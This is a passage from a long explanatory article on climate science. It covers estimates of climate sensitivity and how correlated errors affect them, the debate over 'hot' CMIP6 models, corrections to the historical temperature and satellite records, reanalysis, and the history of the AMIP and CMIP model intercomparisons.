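Because the terms multiply, a value that any one line of evidence makes very improbable ends up improbable, however well it fits the others, so no single line has to be conclusive. If one line showed only that sensitivity is above 3°C, and another only that it is between 0 and 4°C, the two ranges would look very different, but together they would narrow sensitivity to between 3 and 4°C.

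For the first term, the group estimated each feedback separately, using detailed simulations and satellite observations of how clouds respond to ordinary changes in the weather. The sum was −1.30 watts per square metre per degree, plus or minus 0.44.

The temperature record gave −1.07, plus or minus 0.55, after a large correction for what researchers call the pattern effect. Tropical seas have so far warmed most where they were already warm, which favours clouds that cool the planet. Climate models predict that the warming will even out, in which case a sensitivity calculated directly from the record would be too low. Even with the correction, the record was the strongest evidence against a low sensitivity, but it did little to rule out a high one.

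Ancient climates provide stronger evidence against high sensitivity. The greenhouse gas forcing during the coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, is well documented because ice cores preserve bubbles of air from the time. Sherwood and colleagues found that evidence from cold periods best fits a sensitivity of about 2.5°C. For sensitivity to be 6°C, the ice age would have to have been 7°C colder than the pre-industrial climate, which is at the extreme end of published estimates, and the ice sheets would have to have cooled the planet less than half as much as most studies suggest. Evidence from warm periods, chiefly one about three million years ago, best fits 3.2°C, with a much wider margin of uncertainty.

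Multiplying the lines of evidence together gave a median of 3.1°C, a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. The group then repeated the calculation with different assumptions, including a different prior, which is the probability assigned to each value before considering the evidence. The main calculation started with all feedback strengths equally probable, and an alternative started with all sensitivities up to 20°C equally probable. Sherwood and Forest report that changing the prior moved one end of the range about as much as leaving out a line of evidence. In every test the group considered plausible, the 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C and the 90% range within 2.0 to 5.7°C.

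In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range (66%) of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range (90%) of 2 to 5°C. It used the same three lines of evidence and a fourth, which infers sensitivity from observations of quantities that correlate with sensitivity across climate models. These figures are approximate because the IPCC rounded to the nearest half degree and set each end of the likely range about halfway between the best estimate and the corresponding end of the very likely range. It had only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5°C.

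### What a second estimate is worth

That narrowing depends on how independent the lines of evidence are, as a small calculation can show. Climate sensitivity is the forcing from doubled CO2, taken here as 3.9 watts per square metre, divided by the net feedback, ignoring the minus sign. If one study puts the feedback at 1.3, plus or minus 0.5 (one standard deviation, or about two chances in three), the central sensitivity is 3.0°C and the range runs from 3.9/1.8 to 3.9/0.8, or 2.2 to 4.9°C. The upper end is 1.9°C above the centre and the lower end only 0.8°C below it, again because dividing by a small number stretches the upper end.

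Now suppose there are two studies, one with a feedback of 1.2 and the other 1.4, each plus or minus 0.5. Their average is again 1.3. If their errors are unrelated, they will sometimes cancel, and the uncertainty of the average is 0.5 divided by the square root of two, or 0.35. But both studies may have used the same faulty assumption, and averaging does nothing to remove an error that they have in common. If s is the shared part of each study's error and u is the part peculiar to it, the uncertainty of an average of n studies is

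√(s² + u²/n)

| Evidence | Net feedback | Sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| One study | 1.3 ± 0.5 | 2.2 to 4.9 |
| Two studies, nothing shared | 1.3 ± 0.35 | 2.4 to 4.1 |
| Two studies, half the error variance shared | 1.3 ± 0.43 | 2.3 to 4.5 |
| Two studies, all the error shared | 1.3 ± 0.5 | 2.2 to 4.9 |

In the last row, the second study adds no information, so treating it as independent would give a range of 2.4 to 4.1°C that the evidence does not support. In the third row, half the variance is shared. As n grows, u²/n approaches zero but s² remains, so the uncertainty can never fall below 0.35, and a hundred such studies would be slightly less informative than two independent ones.

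Sherwood and colleagues looked for shared errors of this kind, and one worried them. The observed temperature contrast between warmer and cooler tropical seas has grown, which climate models do not fully reproduce. If this growth is a lasting response to CO2 rather than a temporary one, the pattern correction to the temperature record is too large. The estimate of cloud feedback also assumes that the warming will even out, so both lines of evidence would overstate sensitivity.

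They modelled this by giving both estimates a common error of 0.21. Treating the two lines of evidence as independent gave a 90% range of 2.2 to 6.9°C, and allowing for the common error widened it to 2.1 to 7.4°C. The change is modest because the errors the two lines did not share were much bigger. A larger common error would have widened the range more, and the group had to assume its size. They could not run the same test for a mistake nobody had thought of, so they also repeated the full calculation, leaving out each line of evidence in turn.

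These ranges also show how much of the upper limit rests on ancient climates. Without them it is around 7°C, and with them 4.7°C.

### The hot models

The range of sensitivities across climate models widened while Sherwood and colleagues were narrowing their estimate. Flynn and Mauritsen (2020), in *On the climate sensitivity and historical warming evolution*, compared the fifth and sixth phases of CMIP. Sensitivities ranged from 2.0 to 4.7°C in the fifth phase, with a mean of 3.2°C, and from 1.8 to 5.5°C in the sixth, with a mean of 3.7°C. Five of the 25 models in the sixth phase exceeded 5°C. Clouds accounted for most of the increase. As the simulated world warmed, low clouds outside the tropics shrank and became less reflective to a greater degree than in the earlier models.

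This is some evidence against the harsher version of the anchoring charge. If developers had discarded every climate model with a sensitivity outside the accepted range, they would not have submitted these.

The hot models did cause trouble for the IPCC, whose earlier reports had mostly used the average and spread of all the climate models, a practice that critics called model democracy. The models were never truly independent, but their spread had happened to agree with the other evidence, so the result was reasonable. With the hot models included, the spread no longer agreed. Several studies had also found that the most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers had tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating it too.

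For its 2021 projections of global temperature, the IPCC therefore stopped using the raw average of climate models. It combined three published methods with an emulator. The methods give more weight to models that match the observed warming, and the emulator is a much simpler climate model adjusted to the new sensitivity range. The resulting projections for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the raw average, depending on future emissions.

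This helped only people who needed a global average. Researchers studying rainfall, crop failures or heatwaves in one region still needed the full simulations, and many kept averaging all the climate models. In 2022 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues published advice for these researchers in *Nature* and explained it in Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022). One option is to leave out models that warm too quickly or too slowly. They recommend screening by the transient climate response, which is the warming when CO2 has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Keeping only models between 1.4 and 2.2°C gives projections close to the IPCC's own and discards 40% of the models. Screening by equilibrium sensitivity works about as well but discards 60%.

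The other option is to keep every climate model and compare them at the same level of warming instead of the same date. To study a world that is 2°C warmer, a researcher takes each simulation at the time it reaches 2°C, whether that is 2040 or 2070. A hot model reaches 2°C early, but its simulated rainfall at that point may be as good as any other model's. Policymakers will still need a separate estimate of when 2°C will arrive.

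Hausfather and colleagues wanted to keep the hot models, since there is more than a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 5°C and these are the simulations to use for studying that case. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) thought that even this gave the hot models too little weight, and objected in a letter to *Nature* titled *Climate impact assessments should not discount `hot' models*.

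Screening by recent warming can wrongly reject a climate model as too sensitive. Sherwood and Forest point out that climate models generally miss the uneven warming of the tropical seas, and that this contributes to their excess warming in recent decades. Ancient climates offer a separate check. One very sensitive climate model exaggerated past climate changes far beyond what the geological evidence allows, and an improved version with a sensitivity of 4°C predicted them well.

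### Lower and higher estimates

In 2022 Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher in Britain, reworked the calculation of Sherwood and colleagues and got a median of 2.16°C, with a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7°C. He said he had corrected errors in the original. Sherwood and Forest reply that these were differences of opinion about method, and add that by his own account they hardly affected the answer. They attribute his lower result mainly to his decisions to reject a large pattern effect and to assume that aerosols had cooled the planet less. *Comment on “Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?”* (Lewis, 2025) disputed their criticism in the same journal.

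Ken Rice's *Climate Sensitivity* (2025), a post on the blog And Then There's Physics, offers a rough check on Lewis's view that a sensitivity of 1.5 to 2°C is quite plausible. The world has already warmed by about 1.5°C and has recently been gaining energy at more than 1 watt per square metre, though the forcing has not yet reached that of doubled CO2. If it had reached that level, taken as 3.9 watts per square metre, 1.5°C of warming would have offset 2.9 of those watts, or 1.93 per degree. At that rate, offsetting all 3.9 watts would take 2.0°C of warming. A smaller forcing gives a higher sensitivity. A sensitivity below 2°C would therefore require some of the recent warming or energy gain to be internal variability, which is possible but is an extra assumption.

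Hansen, whose simulations supplied the upper bound in 1979, has since raised his estimate. *Climate sensitivity, sea level and atmospheric carbon dioxide* (Hansen, Sato and colleagues, 2013) used the end of an earlier ice age to estimate a sensitivity of 3 to 4°C. In 2025 he and his colleagues raised that to 4.5°C, plus or minus 0.5. They argued that aerosols had been offsetting more of the greenhouse warming than the IPCC believed, and that some of that offset warming appeared after 2020, when new rules cut the sulphur in ships' fuel. Most other estimates of the forcing from those rules are several times smaller than theirs. A sensitivity of 4.5°C is within the 90% range of Sherwood and colleagues, so the bigger disagreement is over Hansen's narrow margin of error, which would make 3°C very unlikely.

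Lewis and Hansen disagree with the IPCC in opposite directions partly because the cooling from aerosols is poorly measured. Suppose the planet has warmed by 1.2°C, greenhouse gases exert a forcing of 3.8 watts per square metre, and 0.9 watts are still going into the ocean. If aerosols offset 0.8 watts, the sensitivity is 2.2°C. If they offset 1.6 watts, it is 3.6°C. To settle this, researchers would need to know how much aerosol there is now and how much there was before industry, when nobody was measuring it, and better thermometers would do little to help.

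Newer estimates have mostly stayed near the middle of the range. Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, used observations of how much of the world's cloud is ice. Cloud ice turns to liquid droplets as the air warms, and droplets reflect more sunlight, so a climate model that starts with too much ice will underestimate the warming.

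Several studies since 2020 have reported narrower ranges than Sherwood and colleagues did. Sherwood and Forest do not accept that the uncertainty has shrunk much, because each study tends to use one reasonable method and leave out the spread that other reasonable methods would give. They think the 2020 and 2021 ranges are still about right. They also expect sensitivity to become a less useful guide to future warming if countries cut emissions sharply, because changes in aerosols and ocean currents would then matter more.

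## How the global temperature record was built, and how the satellite dispute was settled

The temperature record that Sherwood and colleagues used as evidence against a low climate sensitivity begins in the nineteenth century, when hardly anybody was trying to measure the planet's temperature. Sailors and weather observers took readings because ships, armies and farmers wanted forecasts. Climate scientists have since combined about a billion of those readings into a single curve, and they had to correct many of them. People who doubt the warming have often asked whether the corrections created the warming trend.

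### Weather services that had to share

Weather crosses borders, so forecasters need readings from other countries. The historian Paul Edwards, interviewed in Eos, compares the exchange of readings to the post, which works only if countries let each other's letters through. National weather services founded the International Meteorological Organization in 1873 to agree on instruments, units and observing hours, but it could only make recommendations.

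*Meteorology as Infrastructural Globalism* (Edwards, 2006) describes how badly the worldwide collection of weather data worked at first. The Réseau Mondial ("worldwide network") set out to collect monthly averages of temperature, pressure and rainfall from about 500 land stations. Most of the data came by mail, in various formats. The volume for 1911 appeared in 1917, later volumes were up to thirteen years late, and the last covered 1932.

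In 1951 the organisation became the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency funded by governments. Members could still refuse a rule if they gave a reason. The Soviet Union kept taking readings every two hours when most countries wanted them every three. In 1955 the WMO separated the practices it considered necessary for a minimum global dataset from those that were only desirable, but for years many countries ignored even the necessary ones. It probably achieved more by helping poorer countries set up weather services, on which it and other UN programmes had spent about $55 million by 1972.

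The International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a coordinated campaign of measurements around the world, brought stricter standards. In the 1960s the WMO built the World Weather Watch, a network that collects and distributes observations automatically. But some weather services began selling their satellite data in the 1980s and stopped supplying it to the WMO, and others withheld their own data in return, according to the conference paper *Data Wars* (2026).

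The Geophysical Year also helped pay for Charles David Keeling's CO2 measurements on Mauna Loa. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so one carefully run station far from cities and forests can track the global trend. Keeling checked his instrument against cylinders of gas with a known CO2 content, which removed the old objection that a reading might only show smoke from a nearby factory. The concentration was about 315 parts per million in 1958 and is now above 420. Temperature is much harder to track because it differs from one valley to the next.

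### From readings to a global average

Suppose a weather station moves from a town roof to an airfield in 1950 and its readings drop by 0.6°C, while its neighbours' do not. The move caused the drop. In a process researchers call homogenization, a computer program can find the jump by comparing each station with its neighbours, then lower the readings from before the move by 0.6°C. The station's written history, if it survives, may confirm the date of the move.

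The philosopher Wendy Parker describes the next steps in *Climate Science* (2024). Researchers subtract each station's own long-term average from its readings. If the average is 24.3°C, readings of 24.4, 24.6 and 24.1 become +0.1, +0.3 and −0.2. This removes the error from a thermometer that always reads one degree too high. The differences are also similar over much larger distances than the temperatures themselves, which helps when the nearest station is hundreds of kilometres away. Researchers then average the differences within boxes on a map, so that a region with many stations does not count for more than an equally large one with few. They process the ocean data separately and combine it with the land data at the end. Research groups disagree about how to handle boxes with no data, and some leave them blank.

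The historian Paul Edwards sums this up in *A Vast Machine* (2010) as "without models, there are no data". His "models" include climate models, the formulas that turn scattered readings into a global map, and the weather models that fill in the gaps. He was answering people who wanted to ignore climate models and wait for real data. He expects the record to keep changing slightly as researchers find more old logbooks and errors, while the different versions stay close to the same trend.

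If researchers need models to make the data, as he argues, then using the data to test climate models may be circular. That depends on what each correction assumes.

### Buckets and engine intakes

Before the Second World War, most sailors measured sea temperature by hauling up a bucket of water and putting a thermometer in it. Some of the water evaporated on deck and cooled the rest. Canvas buckets, which gradually replaced wooden ones, were easier to handle but lost heat faster. Later, ships' engineers read the temperature of the seawater pumped in to cool the engines, which the engine room usually warmed slightly.

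Suppose the sea stays at exactly 20.0°C. A sailor with a canvas bucket reads 19.5°C, and some years later an engineer reads 20.2°C. Combining the two readings in one series will show 0.7°C of warming that never happened.

To correct a bucket reading, researchers calculate how much a bucket of each type would cool, given the season and the part of the ocean, and then estimate how many ships used each type. If canvas buckets cool the water by 0.5°C and wooden ones by 0.1°C, and three quarters of the ships used canvas, the correction is

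0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4°C

which they add to the average. This calculation needs the physics of evaporation and some naval history, but nothing about CO2.

The correction can fail if the mix of ships changes suddenly. During the Second World War, most readings came from American ships, which mostly used engine intakes. In late 1945 British ships, which used buckets, returned, and the recorded global temperature fell by about 0.3°C. Researchers thought this cooling was real for decades, until a group noticed in 2008 that temperatures on land had not fallen. Corals from the Indian Ocean later confirmed the wartime error.

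In the main British dataset, the bucket corrections raise ocean temperatures between 1900 and 1940 by about 0.34°C. The record then starts from a higher temperature and shows less warming over the century, so researchers who wanted to exaggerate global warming would not have made these corrections.

The correction may still be too small. In *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations* (2024), Sippel, Kent and colleagues estimated the global temperature twice, once from land data alone and once from ocean data alone. The two estimates agree on the warming from 1850–1900 to 2011–2020, at 1.06 and 1.10°C. But between about 1900 and 1930, the ocean estimate is 0.26°C colder, a far larger gap than internal variability produced in 602 climate simulations.

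This looks like a case of the circularity Edwards's argument raises. Sippel and colleagues used climate models to fill the gaps in both estimates and to decide how large a difference was plausible, and they concluded that climate models agree with reality better than the data had suggested. But they also had other evidence. Coastal weather stations near the supposedly cold water show no cold spell, and corals and other natural records show cooling only in the western Atlantic. The US Weather Bureau had also told its observers to leave the thermometer in the water on deck for at least three minutes, long enough for the sample to cool. American readings from those years are more than 1°C below the modern average, while British ones are only about 0.5°C below. The standard correction assumes that practice changed gradually across the world, so it cannot account for one country's fleet replacing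 another's.

A correction based on coastal stations would be about 0.7°C, twice the present one. Timothy Osborn and John Kennedy, who led the papers describing the land and ocean datasets that Sippel's group used, accepted the finding in *Revised historical record sharpens perspective on global warming* (2024). The larger correction would not change the total warming since the nineteenth century, but it would reduce the warming from 1900 to 1940, the period that Callendar tried to explain.

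### The satellites that showed no warming

In 1990 Roy Spencer of NASA and John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville published a temperature record that did not depend on buckets or weather stations. Instruments on American weather satellites had measured microwaves emitted by oxygen in the air since late 1978. Warmer oxygen emits a stronger signal, so Spencer and Christy could use these measurements to calculate monthly temperatures for deep layers of the atmosphere, as NASA Earthdata explains. Spencer told reporters that they saw no long-term warming or cooling over the first ten years, according to the Bangor Daily News. Data up to early 1994 showed a slight cooling trend in the lower atmosphere.

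Climate models consistently predict that greenhouse gases will warm the lower atmosphere along with the ground, and that in the tropics the upper part of this layer will warm even more. *Tropospheric temperature trends* (Thorne, Lanzante and colleagues, 2011) describes how Spencer and Christy's satellite record made this prediction much more important. The satellites covered nearly the whole planet, unlike thermometers. According to Physics World's *Global warming confirmed from space* (1998), by 1998 the satellites showed cooling of 0.05°C per decade while surface measurements showed warming of 0.13°C, and the difference led some politicians to doubt global warming.

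The satellite record needed heavy processing too. The instrument receives microwaves from a thick layer of air, including part of the stratosphere, which was cooling. It also scans from side to side, and a slanting view passes through more air, so more of its signal comes from high up. Spencer and Christy used the slanting views to remove the stratosphere:

lower atmosphere = 4 × inner views − 3 × outer views

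This works, but it multiplies small errors. Wentz and Schabel reported in *Effects of orbital decay on satellite-derived lower-tropospheric temperature trends* (1998) that the satellites were losing altitude. Drag from the thin air at that height lowered them by an average of 1.2 km a year, according to Down To Earth's *Skeptics lose their main foothold in the global warming debate*. From a lower orbit, the outer views slant less and receive more of their signal from warmer air near the ground. Suppose this adds a false warming of 0.05°C per decade to the outer views and 0.01°C to the inner ones. The formula then gives 4 × 0.01 − 3 × 0.05 = −0.11, a false cooling of 0.11°C per decade. Wentz and Schabel calculated an error of about that size, and removing it changed the trend from −0.05 to +0.07°C per decade.

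Christy agreed that the effect was real but said he had found three other errors that nearly cancelled it, which left a trend of −0.01.

One remaining problem was that each satellite is supposed to pass over a place at the same local time, but its orbit drifts. A satellite that starts by passing at two in the afternoon and ends up passing at five will record a cooling even if the climate has not changed. To correct for this, researchers need to know how temperature varies over the day. The Alabama group estimated this by comparing measurements from the left and right of the satellite's path, where the local time differs slightly, but a very small tilt of the satellite can ruin that comparison. Carl Mears and Frank Wentz, at the company Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), took the daily cycle from a climate model instead. In *The Effect of Diurnal Correction on Satellite-Derived Lower Tropospheric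 Temperature* (Mears and Wentz, 2005), they reported that their correction in the tropics had the opposite sign from the one in use. With their correction, the satellite record showed that the tropical air had warmed about as much as the surface.

The Alabama group also accepted this. Christy (2007) used a new version of the record and credited Mears and Wentz with pointing out the error.

| Version of the satellite record | Trend in the lower atmosphere (°C per decade) |
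|---|---|
| Spencer and Christy, 1990 | About 0 |
| Alabama, before the orbital correction | −0.05 |
| Wentz and Schabel, 1998 | +0.07 |
| Christy's reply, 1998 | −0.01 |
| Alabama, before the 2005 correction | +0.09 |
| Alabama, after the 2005 correction | +0.12 |
| RSS, 2005 | +0.19 |

The versions cover different years, and much of the rise in the trend between Christy's reply and 2005 came from several warm years at the end of the record. Only the increase from +0.09 to +0.12°C per decade came from correcting for the time of day, and it was within the margin of error of 0.05°C per decade that Spencer and Christy had given.

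The groups still disagree about the rate of warming. By 2025 the Alabama record showed about 0.15°C per decade and the RSS record a little over 0.2°C. They differ partly because of the daily cycle and partly because of the calibration of the NOAA-9 satellite, which may have lowered Alabama's trend for the middle of the atmosphere from 0.080 to 0.038°C per decade between 1979 and 2009. An article on Skeptical Science reported that RSS and a group at the US weather agency NOAA both found stronger warming higher up, as climate models predict, and that the Alabama group did not. The NOAA group has since rebuilt its record and found a lower trend, closer to Alabama's. Researchers no longer argue about whether the satellites show warming, but they have not settled whether climate models overestimate warming in the upper air over the tropics.

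### Reanalysis

A weather service has to combine satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations several times a day to start its next forecast. Reanalysis applies the same method to past weather:

1. Run a weather model for a few hours from the last known state of the atmosphere.
2. Compare this forecast with the observations from the same hours.
3. Move the forecast towards the observations, and move it further where the forecast is less reliable than the instruments.
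4. Start the next forecast from the result.

Suppose the forecast temperature for a town is 15.0°C with a typical error of 1.0°C, and a thermometer there reads 16.0°C with a typical error of 0.5°C. The share of the difference to accept is the forecast's squared error divided by the sum of both squared errors:

1.0² / (1.0² + 0.5²) = 0.8

The adjusted temperature is 15.8°C, and its typical error is 0.45°C, slightly smaller than the thermometer's. The reading also improves the estimate for places without a thermometer. If forecast errors for a nearby village have the same typical size as those for the town and a correlation of 0.5 with them, the village's estimated temperature rises half as much as the town's, or 0.4°C. The next forecast carries these changes downwind.

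The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produced ERA5, the reanalysis used to train the learned climate models in AIMIP. It gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940. Its designated successor, ERA6, uses a newer weather model and a finer grid. Researchers use one version of the weather model for the whole period, because an upgrade halfway through could look like a change in climate. They can't keep the set of observations constant, so when a new satellite starts or an old balloon station closes, the reanalysis may shift slightly even if the weather does not. Parker also points out that reanalyses sometimes come without any estimate of their uncertainty, partly because some of the weather model's simplifications are hard to correct for in a principled way.

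Gaps in observation are therefore a problem for climate scientists as well as forecasters. In early 2025 the US National Weather Service, short of staff after federal job cuts, suspended balloon launches at Omaha, Rapid City and Kotzebue, Alaska, and reduced several other stations from two launches a day to one. That June the US military announced that it would stop distributing microwave data that researchers use to track sea ice, then agreed to continue until September 2026. Forecasters can partly replace a lost balloon with aircraft or satellite data. A long record is harder to repair, because researchers correct for a change of instrument by running the old and new ones side by side, which they cannot do once the old one has gone.

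### Could the data have contradicted the climate models?

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, distrusted the existing land records and set up Berkeley Earth to make a new one. His group used far more stations and handled jumps in their readings differently. It split a station's record at each jump and treated the pieces as separate stations, instead of adjusting one to fit the other. The group found nearly the same warming as the other groups had. It also compared well-placed stations with those near buildings and concrete, and found no statistically significant difference in the warming.

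Parker uses this case to explain when agreement between studies counts as evidence. Another study with the same data and methods would add little, just as a second estimate of climate sensitivity adds less if it shares the first one's errors. A new study helps if it rules out another explanation for the agreement. Critics had suggested that researchers corrected false cooling more often than false warming, or that they had colluded to manipulate the data. Neither explanation is plausible once a group of doubters gets the same result with its own method.

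Unlike Berkeley Earth, the 20th Century Reanalysis used no thermometer readings from land. Gilbert Compo and his colleagues gave a weather model air pressure readings, sea temperatures and some other data about the atmosphere, such as the amount of volcanic particles, and it produced a similar warming over land. Growing cities cannot have caused that result directly, because their heat does not raise barometer readings as it does thermometer readings. But the sea temperatures came from ships, so the result is not independent of the bucket corrections.

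None of these methods relies on the assumption that CO2 warms the planet. The more serious worry is that researchers look harder for mistakes in data that disagree with climate models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* notes that more than one conflict between data and models has ended largely in the models' favour. The satellite dispute ended that way, and the dispute over the cold ocean temperatures recorded in the early twentieth century may too. If Spencer and Christy had found strong warming in 1990, fewer people might have checked how fast the satellites were losing altitude.

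But Wentz and Schabel did not need a climate model to calculate the effect of a falling satellite, and Christy could check their work. Mears and Wentz's correction for the time of day is more open to the charge of circularity. They acknowledge in *Cross-Calibrating Satellite Microwave Sounders and the Influence of the Diurnal Cycle* (Mears and Wentz, 2017) that earlier versions of their record used climate model output for this correction. A climate model can simulate the temperature difference between 2 and 5 p.m. well and still be wrong about the effect of doubled CO2, so using one here does not build the expected warming into the data. However, an error in the simulated daily cycle could change the measured trend, which is one reason to keep the Alabama record as a comparison.

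## From AMIP to CMIP7: many climate models under one protocol

In the 1980s each group of climate modellers chose its own experiment, so nobody knew how much of the disagreement between climate models came from the models themselves and how much from the set-up. Better temperature records could not resolve this. In papers published in 1989 and 1990, Robert Cess of the State University of New York at Stony Brook and his colleagues removed the differences in set-up by giving the same test to a growing number of atmospheric models, 19 in the end.

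Each group ran its model's atmosphere in a permanent July, changed the temperature of the whole sea surface by a fixed amount, and recorded how much the planet's energy loss to space changed. This reversed the usual calculation, which adds CO2 and waits for the sea to warm. The more extra energy the planet loses per degree of warming, the lower the model's sensitivity. Sensitivity measured this way varied about threefold across the models. When Cess's group repeated the calculation using only clear-sky radiation, most of the disagreement disappeared.

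Two climate models can illustrate why that points to clouds. Under clear skies, both lose an extra 2.1 watts per square metre to space for each degree of warming, but with clouds included, the first loses 2.5 watts and the second 1.0. A forcing of 4 watts per square metre would therefore warm both by 1.9°C without the effect of clouds, but with it the first would warm by 1.6°C and the second by 4.0°C. The comparison could not show which group's clouds were right, but it showed all 19 groups that they should examine how their models treated clouds.

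### From one experiment to 322

The US Department of Energy had started that comparison, and in 1989 it set up a permanent centre for such work, the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison (PCMDI), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The first large project was AMIP, the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project. Every group had to simulate the ten years from 1979 to 1988 using the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice, the same sunlight and the same CO2. Durack and colleagues report that many groups had never run their climate model for longer than one year. PCMDI supplied the computer time.

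The models in AMIP did not simulate the ocean. CMIP, which began in 1995, compared coupled models, which simulate the ocean and atmosphere together. In the first phase, modelling groups simulated only the present climate, with CO2 and other outside influences held constant. The second phase added a run in which CO2 rises by 1% a year. The third added simulations of the twentieth century, which researchers could compare with the temperature record, and of several possible futures.

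CMIP had no official fourth phase. After the third, several groups ran simulations with one forcing at a time and informally called them CMIP4, but never put them in a common archive. The organisers then named the next phase CMIP5 to match the IPCC's fifth assessment, so CMIP7 is the sixth phase.

| Project | Planning began | Experiments | Participants | Data (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP, first phase | 1989 | 1 | 27 atmospheric models | About 1 |
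| CMIP1 | 1995 | 1 | 18 climate models | About 1 |
| CMIP2 | 1997 | 2 | 18 climate models | About 500 |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 12 | 25 climate models | 39,000 |
| CMIP5 | 2008 | 37 | 26 groups | 1.5 million |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 322 | 49 groups | Over 16 million |

The participant numbers for the first three phases of CMIP come from CMIP's own history, and the rest from Durack and colleagues.

### The experiments every group must run

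No group runs all 322 experiments. To take part, a group has to complete a short list of them called the DECK (Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, the German for climate). *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current list.

| Experiment | What the group does | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
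| Control | Keeps conditions as they were around 1850 | Internal variability, and any drift |
| Sudden quadrupling | Multiplies CO2 by four in one step | Feedbacks and climate sensitivity |
| Gradual rise | Raises CO2 by 1% a year | The pace of warming while the ocean takes up heat |
| Atmosphere only | Prescribes the observed sea temperatures and ice, as in AMIP | Errors in the atmosphere, apart from those in the ocean |
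| Historical | Applies the known forcings since 1850 | How well the climate model matches the record |
| Fixed sea | Changes the forcing but holds the sea at its pre-industrial temperature | The forcing itself |

Researchers can estimate the climate sensitivity from the sudden quadrupling without waiting for the ocean to settle, using the energy equation ΔN = ΔF + αΔT. Suppose a simulated planet has warmed by 3.0°C after some years and is still gaining 4.0 watts per square metre. After 150 years it has warmed by 5.0°C and is gaining 1.6. The imbalance has fallen by 2.4 watts over 2 degrees, so α is −1.2. Removing the last 1.6 watts will take another 1.3°C, for a total of 6.3°C. Quadrupling is two doublings, so the sensitivity is half of that, about 3.2°C. In practice researchers fit a line through all the years. The points tend to curve away from a straight line as the pattern of warming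 changes, so Dunne and colleagues recommend running the experiment for 300 years instead of 150.

The runs with fixed sea surface temperatures became compulsory only in CMIP7. If the sea cannot warm, the planet can do little to restore its energy balance, so the imbalance is close to the forcing. Knowing the forcing makes it easier to detect when a climate model with a high sensitivity matches past warming because its forcing is too weak, a problem that Kiehl's 2007 comparison hinted at.

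### Two rules and a great many file names

Durack and colleagues single out two changes that came with these projects, in which groups agreed to release their output to other researchers and to follow one experimental design. Before that, a group and its close collaborators usually analysed their own simulations, and outsiders who wanted to compare two climate models had to use results from different experiments.

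Releasing output was of limited use while every centre stored its data in its own way. By 1997 the archives held tens of thousands of files in various formats. Since CMIP3, each file has contained one variable under a fixed name, such as "ts" for surface temperature or "pr" for precipitation, along with the names of the institution, climate model and experiment. A researcher can therefore write one program and run it on the output of every climate model. Modelling groups had to rewrite their output in a format that some did not know, so PCMDI wrote software to help.

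Access to the data widened in the same period. Researchers had to register a project to use AMIP data, and the first phase had 26 such projects. CMIP3 opened its archive to anyone, including students, and by 2009 users had downloaded about twelve times as much data as it contained. The Earth System Grid Federation, a network of data centres, has stored the output since CMIP5.

Outside users also find mistakes. In CMIP3 their reports led one centre to withdraw all its simulations because of a serious bug in its climate model. The CMIP6 error register lists more than 460 problems, and the groups have resolved over half of them. Fewer than a quarter of the groups used the register, though, so there are probably more problems than it lists.

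Modelling groups shared an experimental design before they shared inputs. In CMIP5, NASA and another US centre, GFDL, used different histories of the sun, volcanic eruptions and land use, so a difference between their historical simulations could have come from the inputs rather than the climate models. A project founded in 2016 supplies common inputs.

Sharing inputs removes one source of disagreement, but an error in those inputs can affect every group. By February 2026 a user had noticed that the ozone data for CMIP7 jumped between the control and historical experiments, according to CMIP IPO's *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups* (2026), a log of notices from the project's coordinating office. The corrected file contained about 10% more ozone for the historical period. CMIP's leaders advised groups that rely on the file to repeat their simulations if they could. In April the office announced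 another correction, because the files for two future scenarios had set all emissions from burning vegetation to zero. If nobody had spotted these mistakes, many climate models would have shared them, and comparing the models' results would not have revealed them.

Everything beyond the entry list is voluntary. In CMIP6, researchers could propose an intercomparison project on a topic such as volcanic eruptions, ancient climates or the effect of the COVID lockdowns. To ensure enough participants for a useful comparison, the organisers approved a project only if at least eight modelling groups committed to running it. They set no such minimum for the 2,062 individual variables they requested. Two groups or fewer supplied 562 of these, and no group supplied 185.

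National governments pay for most of this work through their own modelling centres. The US Department of Energy and the European Commission have paid for much of the data network, and the European Space Agency funds and hosts the coordinating office. Dunne and colleagues complain that the centres, the people who prepare the inputs and those who run the archive have no lasting funding.

### Tracing an error to a component

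Cess's test worked because a climate model has parts that researchers can examine separately. In *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues call the result component-level understanding, the ability to identify which part of a climate model makes it fail or succeed. This takes more than knowing that a model has passed a test or which inputs go with which outputs. They think people trust conventional climate models partly because of this understanding, and that developers of learned climate models will have to build in interpretable parts before those models can earn the same kind of trust.

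Developers can use the entry experiments to find which part of a model causes an error. If a climate model makes the Amazon too dry, they can check the atmosphere-only run, which uses observed sea temperatures. If the error disappears there, it probably started in the ocean or in the exchange between ocean and atmosphere. If it remains, they can use another experiment, which drives the land component with observed weather, to check whether the model still gets soil and vegetation wrong when the rainfall is right.

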